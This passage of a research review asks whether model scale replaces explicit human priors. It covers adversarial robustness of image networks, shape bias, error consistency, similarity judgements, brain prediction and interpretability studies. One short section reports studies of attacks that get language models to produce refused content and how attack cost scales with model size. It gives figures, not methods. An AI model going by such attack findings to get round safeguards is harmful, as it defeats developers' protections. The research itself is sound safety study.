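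Using answers from the three people and GPT-4, the researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their original labels after the attacks. In 39 per cent of these, there seemed to be a different object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the rest, it was hard to make out any object. Leaving out all 727 raised the network's score to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent.

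Adversarial training usually relies on the rule that a picture's label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 8 steps. This rule only approximates human judgement, so a network that followed human judgement exactly would lose points on this benchmark. Part of the apparent gap between networks and people therefore comes from a badly specified prior, which more data would not correct.

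The numbers are rough, and the close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may partly be luck. Three researchers are a small and unusual sample, and tiny CIFAR-10 photographs are sometimes hard to recognise even before an attack. The attacks were also designed to fool one particular network. Attacks on a more robust network would produce different images, and people might do better or worse on those.

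### The record since 2024

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow since then. The network that set the 2024 record still tops RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. A modified version scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack but only 73.10 per cent under a stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may have stalled as much from a lack of new entries as from a hard limit.

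Even the existing scores may overstate how robust networks are. According to *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025), synthetic training images help networks most on the test images they most closely resemble. Training on the 1 per cent of synthetic images most similar to the test images could give about as much robustness as training on all of them. If so, adding data has partly meant adding images that happen to resemble the test images, and the networks may be less robust on other photographs.

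Larger and more varied datasets have given better results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by starting with small images and weak attacks, then finishing with full-sized images and stronger attacks. This let them train on more than a billion web images, with captions in place of class labels. The table shows their networks' results on ImageNet as they increased network size, dataset size and training length. The robust accuracies are for a simpler attack than AutoAttack, and this attack could change each colour value by at most 4 steps.

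| Network | Different images available | Images processed in the main stage, with repeats | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
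| Huge | 13 million | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Huge | about 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Going from the large network to the huge one barely improved robustness with the smallest dataset, but improved it by 2.2 points with ten times as many different images. More varied images also helped when the length of training stayed the same, which suggests that variety itself matters.

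Their largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6 per cent for the previous best. It used about 12 times as much computation. The power law that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 predicts a gain of only about 1.5 points from that increase. The new network also had far more varied data and a more efficient training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation. But it does show that progress isn't always as slow as it was on CIFAR-10. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reported 71.54 per cent on ImageNet using synthetic images.

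All of these networks used adversarial training. The curves therefore show how much robustness scale adds once people have specified which changes to an input shouldn't matter, not that scale can replace that choice. The 0.0 per cent score for an ordinarily trained network is better evidence of what happens without that choice.

Scale did extend some of the prior's benefit to kinds of change that people had not specified. Wang and colleagues trained their networks only against attacks that limit the largest change to any colour value. Their biggest network was also more robust than the previous best when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the change (70.4 per cent against 56.2) or to the sum of all the changes (46.7 against 33.8).

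Making a network robust still lowers its ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared the robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs, depending on the benchmark. This fits the 2019 finding that non-robust features are useful. But scale reduces the loss, and the table shows that larger networks with more data improved in both robustness and ordinary accuracy.

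### Language models

Attacks on language models usually try to make a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three sizes of the same language model, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With one attack method, the attacker needed about 20 times as much computation to break the largest model as the smallest. With another, the attacker needed 2.8 times as much. The largest model takes roughly 14 times as much computation to run as the smallest, which may explain much of the 20-fold increase. In the end, the attacks succeeded about equally often regardless of model size.

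Larger language models seem to learn more efficiently from adversarial training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on text classifiers of different sizes and calculated how much adversarial training each needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10 per cent. The required computation grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computation for its defence. The computation for its original training would grow faster, so defence would take up a smaller share of the total. But this result applies to a fixed attack, and in the experiments that produced the data, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did.

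Canale's survey of earlier work includes another comparison, of models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Those trained on human feedback became harder to break as size increased, while the others showed no such trend. This resembles the results for images, where size helps much more when models are trained to be robust. But other researchers found no link between size and resistance to attack among models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and one kind of attack works faster on larger models. These trends may not hold for the current best models, which are well ahead of all the models tested.

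### Models that take both images and text

Many current models also accept images, which gives attackers another input to manipulate. These models typically use an image network, often CLIP, to process images for a language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) replaced the usual CLIP network with image networks, including Wang and colleagues', that had been trained adversarially on web-scale images and captions. Under strong attacks, the resulting models answered questions about images more accurately, by an average of 11.7 per cent, than models with earlier defences, which had kept the image network's output close to that of the original CLIP.

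The researchers then tried adversarial training on the whole model. This made the model worse on both clean and attacked images when it started with an ordinary CLIP network, but raised accuracy under attack by a further 4.3 per cent when it started with a robust image network. Adversarial training therefore did not fix visual features that were already fragile. The robust models were also much less likely to produce toxic text when the researchers combined attacked images with harmful requests, although nobody had trained them to resist such requests.

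Malik and colleagues conclude that training on both images and text was crucial, and that scale on images alone would not have been enough. In their tests, image networks trained adversarially on only ImageNet did much worse. But those networks had also seen far fewer images, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the captions rather than the amount of data.

### Ordinary changes in the data

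Scale has a better record against distribution shift, where the data change but nobody is searching for the worst possible input. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, for example, the larger network, trained on far more images, performed much better on heavily pixelated ones.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used changes that leave the object recognisable to people, such as blur and other corruptions, drawings in place of photographs, and semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture. They did not adapt the changes to each model's weak points. For each model, they measured how often a change turned a right answer into a wrong one, and fitted the average to the number of training images D:

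failure rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀ D.

The formula gives a failure rate of about 36 per cent for the smallest dataset and 23 per cent for the largest. That improvement took about 18,000 times as many images. Larger models also did better, by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Models trained on more data tended to be larger too, so part of the apparent gain from data may come from model size.

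The choice of images may also have mattered. DINOv2, which learned from a curated collection, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3 per cent for its largest version. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close, but most CLIP models failed more often than the size of their training sets would predict. If curation explains these results, some of the benefit came from decisions about which images to include rather than from quantity. Those decisions could count as an explicit human prior, depending on why people made them.

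Zimmerli and colleagues trained a standard network further on pictures covered with geometric patterns. It then coped better with new arrangements of the patterns, but not with new colours. Six volunteers who saw similar pictures scored above 93 per cent at every level of difficulty without any such training. Most of the models in the same test became much less accurate even at the easiest level.

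The 300-million-parameter version of DINOv2 had the second-lowest failure rate of the 36 models, yet it was among the networks that collapsed under tiny adversarial changes in *Dithering Defense*. The two studies used different tasks, but that is unlikely to explain so large a contrast. A varied collection of images contains blurred pictures, drawings and objects seen through fences, so it gives a model evidence that an object stays the same under such changes. But it contains almost no pictures altered to fool a network, so adding more photographs does little to favor a rule that resists those alterations over a fragile one.

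## Does scale make models perceive and judge as people do?

Robust accuracy measures how often a model is right under attack, but not whether it relies on the same things as people or fails on the pictures they find hard. Researchers test this by measuring the human alignment of a model's representations, meaning how closely its similarity judgments and errors match those of people. (This is unrelated to alignment with human values.) If scale alone produced a close match on every measure, much of the case for explicit human priors would disappear, but so far the results depend heavily on the measure.

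| Measure | What researchers compare | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | Whether a model names an object by its shape or its texture | Pictures for which the model names neither |
| Error consistency | Whether a model and a person are right and wrong on the same images | Which wrong answer each of them gave |
| Similarity judgements | Which things a model and people find most alike | How either would use those concepts in reasoning |
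| Distortion ratings | How far a distortion moves a model's activations, and how visible people find it | Whether either still recognises the object |
| Brain recordings | How well a model's activations predict brain activity | Whether the prediction depends on anything the model learned |

### Shape and texture

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People were told there was no right answer, then saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9 per cent for people, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16, two common image networks.

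The training data seem to explain much of this difference. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's overall shape, included the right answer in its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Ordinary training on ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a random painting, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless as clues. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent.

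This was an explicit human prior delivered through the data, because the researchers had decided that texture shouldn't determine what an object is. It lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent. A network trained on both kinds of picture, and then further on ordinary photographs, scored 76.7 per cent.

Large models can acquire a strong shape bias without training on repainted pictures. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches and was trained on about 4 billion images. One version reached a shape bias of 87 per cent, a record at the time. Most models then scored between 20 and 30 per cent.

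A high shape bias can be misleading, though. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can score well by naming a few pictures by shape and giving nonsense answers for the rest. It also reports that blurring the test pictures steadily raised the shape bias of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Blurring removes texture without changing the model, so shape bias partly reflects how much fine detail reaches the model.

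### Making the same mistakes

Two good classifiers will agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, a person and a model agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 95 per cent of images and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent. If half of the model's errors instead fall on images that the person also gets wrong, they agree on 95 per cent, and the error consistency is (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.47.

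A difference in accuracy limits error consistency. If a person is right on 70 per cent of images and a model on 95 per cent, their error consistency cannot exceed 0.22, even if the person also misses every image that the model misses. A model that becomes much more accurate than people will therefore look less human on this measure.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 85,120 answers from 90 people with those of 52 models on 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. People saw each image for 0.2 seconds.

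| Network | Training images | Accuracy on the altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, more data | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| BiT, medium dataset (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |

The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but their errors clearly differed from people's. Across all 52 models, those trained on more than the standard ImageNet photographs tended to have higher error consistency, but more data doesn't guarantee this. Of the two ResNet-50s, the one trained on about 700 times as many images was nearly 12 percentage points more accurate, but its error consistency was almost the same. Another ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an error consistency of 0.178, so differences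 of 0.03 probably mean little.

The benefit of scale also depended on the images. More accurate models made errors more like people's on only five of the 17 image sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs). People were still more accurate than the models on those five.

Models often agreed with each other much more than with people. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had an error consistency of 0.74, although their architectures differ. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones, scored only 0.44. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data rely on the same shortcuts, in which case a more flexible architecture would not help.

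Adversarial training, another explicit human prior, also made errors more human-like. It raised a ResNet-50's error consistency with people from 0.178 to 0.240 without any new photographs, about the same as a larger network trained on 940 million images (0.237). But the adversarially trained network was less accurate on the altered images, at 50.1 per cent compared with 54.5, and adversarially trained networks performed poorly on rotated images.

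Wolff and colleagues got a larger effect from an even simpler change. They blurred the test images before showing them to OpenCLIP, which raised its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37 without retraining. The previous record was 0.31, held by Imagen, an image-generating model. Researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made Imagen more human-like, but Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Shrinking OpenCLIP's input in the same way raised its score to 0.35.

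The most effective blur roughly matched how human vision filters out fine detail during a brief glimpse. This small piece of knowledge about the human eye added 0.09 to the score, more than the difference between the first ResNet-50 and CLIP in the table. The researchers chose the blur strength using the benchmark itself, so the gain might be smaller on other images. Blurring may also help by bringing the model's accuracy closer to people's, which raises the highest score the model can reach.

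### What language supervision adds

CLIP made the most human-like errors in the 2021 comparison, and it differed from standard networks in its data, objective and architecture. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which of these mattered. The amount of data was unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Noisy Student was trained on almost as many images and scored only 0.169. However, many of Noisy Student's labels were generated by an earlier network, whereas CLIP's captions came from the web.

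The researchers next tested whether CLIP did well simply because it had better labels. They used it to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, but the new model did not improve much on any measure. A ResNet-50 trained on captions by CLIP's method did surprisingly badly on the altered images, so captions seemed to help only in combination with CLIP's transformer architecture.

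Attaching a larger language model doesn't reliably make an image network see more like a person. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) measured shape bias in models that answer questions about pictures and found no apparent link with the size of the language model. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, had one of the lowest shape biases in the study. The few models further trained on human feedback showed no clear sign that this training increases shape bias.

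### Seeing small differences

People can recognise a dog in a blurred photograph and still notice the blur. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested how closely models match people's sensitivity to such changes, using 25 photographs, each altered in 24 ways at five strengths. People had rated how visible each change was, and the researchers compared those ratings with the distance between a model's activations for the original and the altered picture.

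The models tested came from a collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers that varied in size, data and training method. Larger models matched the human ratings less well. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images processed stayed the same. Showing a model the same images more often made the match worse. So did stronger random alterations to the training images and stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training set too closely, although both techniques usually improve accuracy.

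ViT-22B has a very high shape bias, but it also did badly on a test of this kind. People choose which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original, and researchers check whether the same patch is closer to the original in the model's activations. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports a score of 64.9 for ViT-22B, the lowest of the models compared. An untrained copy scored 62.3, so training on billions of images added only 2.6 points. Calculating distances differently raised the trained model's score to 66.2.

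A likely reason is that training rewards a classifier equally for labelling a sharp picture and a blurred one "dog", which encourages it to ignore the difference. If so, training a larger classifier for longer could make it worse at this task, even as its categories become more like people's.

### Which things seem alike

Similarity judgements test concepts more directly. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open language models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 everyday things, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map on which similar things lie close together. They rotated and rescaled this map to fit one based on 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people,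 and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

Taken alone, model size correlated with a better match (r = 0.45), and so did the amount of training text (r = 0.33). But large models also tend to differ from small ones in other ways. In a regression that included all these properties, neither the number of parameters nor the amount of text made a significant independent contribution.

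| Property of the model | Estimated effect on the match |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | +0.13 |
| Width of the processing layers | +0.049 |
| Width of the main activations | +0.048 |
| Maximum length of text it can process | +0.042 |
| Training on images as well as text | −0.102 |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to answer requests the way people want, had the largest effect. The three rows below it show the effect of an increase in a measured quantity, so the sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable with those of the yes-or-no properties. The negative effect of images is surprising, but it is based on few models and appeared only after the researchers controlled for the other properties.

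If instruction tuning really changes a model's concepts, this is evidence for explicit human priors, because people choose the examples and preferred answers. But the test consisted of instructions, so a base model might have had similar concepts and been worse at answering in the required form. The study is also correlational. It does show that a more capable model need not have more human-like concepts, since GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on reasoning tests. *Human alignment of neural network representations* had likewise found that size made almost no difference to how well image models matched people. Training models on human similarity judgements is a more direct way to bring them closer to people.

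### Predicting brain activity

Researchers can also give a model the same text that people read or hear in a brain scanner. They fit a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's activations, then check how well the formula's predictions correlate with recordings not used in the fit.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies and concluded that larger and more capable models tend to predict brain activity better. One study found that prediction improved with the logarithm of model size. In another, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, did nearly as well as models trained on billions. One group reported that instruction tuning improved prediction by 6 per cent on average, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

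However, larger models also produce more numbers per word, and a formula given more numbers can fit better even if the numbers come from a random network. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this explanation in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*. They first compared 25 trained models from five families, whose activations contained 768 to 9,216 numbers. Larger models predicted the human data significantly better on three of five datasets, which included reading times and brain scans.

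Lin and colleagues then compared trained and untrained versions of Pythia, another family of language models. Larger untrained models also predicted the data better on four of the five datasets. To isolate the effect of training, they subtracted each untrained model's score from that of its trained counterpart, at four depths in the network for each dataset. In 14 of these 20 tests, training contributed significantly less as models grew. On three datasets, its contribution fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

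This is a serious problem for studies that compare only trained models of different sizes. Larger trained models still generally had higher raw scores for predicting brain activity. Other studies in the review removed the influence of simpler information and still found a link between language models and brain activity, so the match isn't entirely an artefact. But the part of the match that comes from learning does not clearly grow with scale.

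### Changing only the objective

Most comparisons between models change several things at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, instead varied only the training objective. Discriminative training teaches a network which label goes with an image. Generative training teaches it which images are likely to occur at all. The researchers combined the two by maximising

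αG + (1 − α)D,

where D measures success at labelling, G measures success at modelling the images, and α sets the balance. They rescaled G so that neither part would dominate by accident, and trained 11 networks with values of α from 0 to 1 for each type of image.

On all six tests of similarity to people, the best network used a mixture. The best value of α was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, about 0.8 for reproducing the spread of people's answers to ambiguous photographs, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the other tests. The best mixed networks had a shape bias close to 70 per cent. A network can label many photographs by texture alone, but modelling whole images well requires representing overall shape.

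The experiment also changed how to interpret an earlier finding that a generative network predicted people's judgements of how glossy a surface looks better than a discriminative one. Those two networks had different architectures. With the same architecture, the purely discriminative network did better than the purely generative one, and an even mixture of the two approaches beat both.

The purely generative networks did badly on classification tests because they never learned to classify, but adding some generative training always improved on training with labels alone. Generative training requires no human judgement about which images look alike, so an objective can make a model more human-like without an explicit human prior about perception. Setting α by checking which value best matches people does add such a prior, though a very small one. The mixed networks still had lower error consistency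 than large image generators such as Imagen, which had learned from much broader data and from captions.

### Why the results conflict

The measures test different things. Varied photographs show the same kind of object with many textures and backgrounds, so training a classifier on them favors learning the object's shape but does not require it to keep track of slight blur. Error consistency can improve as a model's performance approaches that of people, then worsen once the model surpasses them. A single score for "human-likeness" would hide these opposing trends, and even a strong match on broad categories would not show whether people could interpret the model.

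Studies also often change data, objective and size together. When researchers separate them, the benefit of size or data alone usually looks smaller, as it did with the two ResNet-50s and in the regression on language models. Similarly, ViT-22B and a model with 4 billion parameters trained on the same images had similar scores for judging distorted patches, so having more than five times as many parameters made little difference on that task.

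The choice of test images can even create a gap between human and machine performance. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred pictures until most people could no longer recognise the object. At that point, a further small reduction lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but the machines' by only 14. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features the machines lacked, but they had chosen the pictures at the point where people fail. When other researchers chose pictures at the point where a network failed, the network's accuracy dropped more sharply than people's.

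Ordinary test images may also fail to show how people and models differ on ambiguous cases. For *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures that ranged from mostly duck to mostly rabbit. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near the middle of the range. Eight ImageNet classifiers were more inclined to answer "rabbit", and most switched more abruptly. Their architectures made little difference, even though one was modelled on the brain. The researchers suspect that the training data or objective matters more, but they have not yet tested models trained on web-scale images and text.

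## Does scale make models easier to interpret?

A model can group things much as people do and still be impossible to follow on the inside. One of the best-known predictions about whether larger models are easier to follow dates from the same year as the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reported that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected interpretability to fall, rise and fall again as models became stronger:

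- Very simple models, such as linear regression, are clear because each coefficient has a definite meaning.
- Somewhat stronger models are confusing. They lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones that only roughly track the real thing.
- Stronger models have crisper concepts. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet.
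- Beyond roughly human-level performance, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah confirmed the summary and explained that, in the last stage, alien concepts would be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them, but mastering them would take more and more effort. Hubinger thought interpretability might keep rising, or at least level off, if the overseer were more capable than an unaided person.

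Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, thought the evidence from image classifiers was weak. Filan also pointed out that a network could use simple concepts that are hard to find inside it. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring of a brain. A test of Olah's prediction therefore has to measure what people can work out about a network's parts.

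### A test with nine image models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives two reasons why one might expect scale to make models easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues had found that models trained on more images tend to make more human-like mistakes, so perhaps these models also use more human-like features. Larger models also have more neurons, so they might rely less on superposition and represent each feature with its own neuron.

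Their nine classifiers ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained with CLIP's method on 400 million captioned web images rather than on about a million ImageNet photographs. The researchers randomly picked 767 units, each a single neuron or one channel of a layer.

For each unit, a participant saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

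When the example pictures were real photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Scores did not improve with more parameters or more training images. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest architectures scored lower. Models whose errors were more human-like were no easier to interpret either, so matching human judgement more closely doesn't guarantee that people can understand a model's parts.

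One of the nine networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which allows a direct check of the link that Ilyas and colleagues drew between robustness and interpretability. In some trials, the example pictures were synthetic images, made by adjusting pixels until the unit responded strongly. With these, people understood the robust network's units significantly better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training, which is an explicit human prior, brought no clear benefit when the examples were real photographs, and these were more helpful than synthetic images for every network.

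The 80 per cent score is also less impressive than it sounds, because the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers tried slightly less extreme pictures, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with real examples and came close to chance with synthetic ones. People had apparently learned what activates a unit most, but not how it responds to other pictures.

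Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that developers will have to design for interpretability explicitly, as they do with concept bottleneck models, which compute their answers from concepts that people have named. But their largest model was tiny by today's standards, so the results provide little evidence about models near or above human level, where Olah expected the trend in interpretability to change direction.

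### How people can pass without understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can do this task partly by elimination. If one of the new photographs shows corn and the examples show that the unit doesn't detect corn, a participant can pick the other photograph without knowing what the unit does detect.

To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry little or no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent.

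| Network | Score in the 2023 study | Score with uninformative examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 to 27 points |

Elimination had helped people more with ResNet-50, and correcting for it reverses the order of the two networks. The control covered only two of the nine models, so it doesn't overturn the finding that scale brought no gain. But it shows that differences of a few points between models in the older study are unreliable, including the apparent decline in newer architectures.

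### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that cannot be solved by eliminating a wrong answer. They also switched from testing single neurons, which may respond to several unrelated things, to testing features found with sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites x, the list of activations at one point in a network, as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

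Each dᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum as close to x as possible while keeping most of the z values at zero. For most of the networks in this study, x contained 768 numbers and the autoencoder had 7,680 features, of which only 38 could be active at once. The training objective does not refer to human concepts. Researchers hope that when an autoencoder has many features but can use only a few at once, each feature will come to represent a single thing.

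The study compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised, or trained on class labels. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks that learn from large datasets without such labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers picked the three features that contributed most to each network's classification, which gave about 6,000 different features across the six networks.

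Participants studied nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image. In the pointing task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the describing task, they wrote what the feature represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

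The pointing score, which Colin and colleagues call localizability, adjusts for how widely a feature spreads across the picture. Let p be the share of pixels that are less active than the one the person clicked, and q the same share for a pixel of average activation. The score is

0.5 · p/q if p is below q, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − q)/(1 − q) otherwise.

A click on a pixel of average activation therefore always scores 0.5. A click on a pixel more active than 90 per cent of the others scores 0.75 if the feature is confined to a small spot (q = 0.8) and 0.9 if the feature is more spread out (q = 0.5).

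Measures for the describing task included how well a description matched the parts of the pictures where the feature was active (chance level 0.19) and how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

| Network | Pointing score (out of 100) | Match between description and pictures | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
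| Supervised ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on pointing and on both measures of description. CLIP was one of the networks under test and also judged how well descriptions matched the pictures, but six other judges gave broadly similar results.

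People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but the model came last on pointing and on agreement. Jacovi and Goldberg described this problem, in which an explanation convinces people without being accurate. Ranking the models by how well users said they understood them would have put DINOv2 first.

### Size, training method or labels?

Five of the six networks are the same size, so the study mainly tests pretraining methods. Only the two supervised networks allow a comparison of size. ViT-B, whose layers are twice as wide as ViT-S's, scored almost six points higher on pointing and slightly higher on agreement. If anything, this favours scale, but the evidence comes from a single pair of networks.

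Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability. They found no significant correlation between any of their measures and a network's success at classifying images, dividing them into regions or telling which regions belong to the same object. But they tested only six networks, so a correlation had to be very strong to be significant. Even the correlation of −0.77 between success at dividing images into regions and the match of descriptions was not significant (p = 0.072). All the correlations for classification and for dividing images into regions were negative. The data therefore don't support the hope that more capable networks are easier to interpret, and can't rule out that they are harder to interpret.

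Interpretability did correlate strongly with locality, which is how far a feature's activity concentrates in a small part of the picture. For a heatmap x with n pixels, the researchers measured locality as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 for a feature that is equally active everywhere and 1 for a feature confined to one pixel. In a picture with 10,000 pixels, a feature equally active in 100 of them and silent elsewhere scores about 0.91, and one active in 2,500 scores about 0.51. A compact feature gives people something definite to look at, such as a wheel or a patch of fur, whereas a diffuse one leaves them to guess what the active regions have in common. Average locality correlated with the pointing score at 0.91 and with the match of descriptions at 0.99.

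Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern and found no reliable link between how localised a unit's activity was and how well people understood it. Both results could be correct, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual neurons and channels, while Colin and colleagues averaged over each network's autoencoder features and compared whole networks. Networks with compact features might also differ in another way that makes them easier to understand.

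The other property that correlated with interpretability was agreement with people on broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset, the correlation was about 0.85 for all three measures of interpretability. On a second dataset, the correlations were weaker and not significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, did not correlate significantly with interpretability, and neither did attending to the same parts of a picture as people do. The researchers tested 27 correlations, so one or two might look significant by luck. This is a bigger concern for broad similarity than for locality, which has much stronger evidence.

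Developers may be able to make features more local by training for it. DINOv3's training objective explicitly promotes local features, and the model scored 79.6 on pointing, compared with 71 for its predecessor, DINOv2, though people's descriptions matched the pictures hardly any better. Nobody has yet isolated the objective's effect by training two networks that differ only in that objective. If the effect is real, it would support designing models for interpretability, but it wouldn't settle whether the design has to include a human prior. A preference for compact features could come from human perception or equally from the fact that objects occupy limited regions of space.

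The supervised networks may have had another advantage because they learned from labels that people had chosen, though the study did not test this. The researchers then selected the features that mattered most for sorting photographs into ImageNet's human-defined categories. Features that help to separate "mud turtle" from "traffic light" may be easy to name because people named the classes first. If so, the labels supplied a human prior that the foundation models lacked. However, CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions, which also come from people, and they were still harder to interpret than the supervised ViT-B. A fairer test would train identical networks on the same photographs, some with human labels and some without.

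### Language models, from neurons to autoencoders and back

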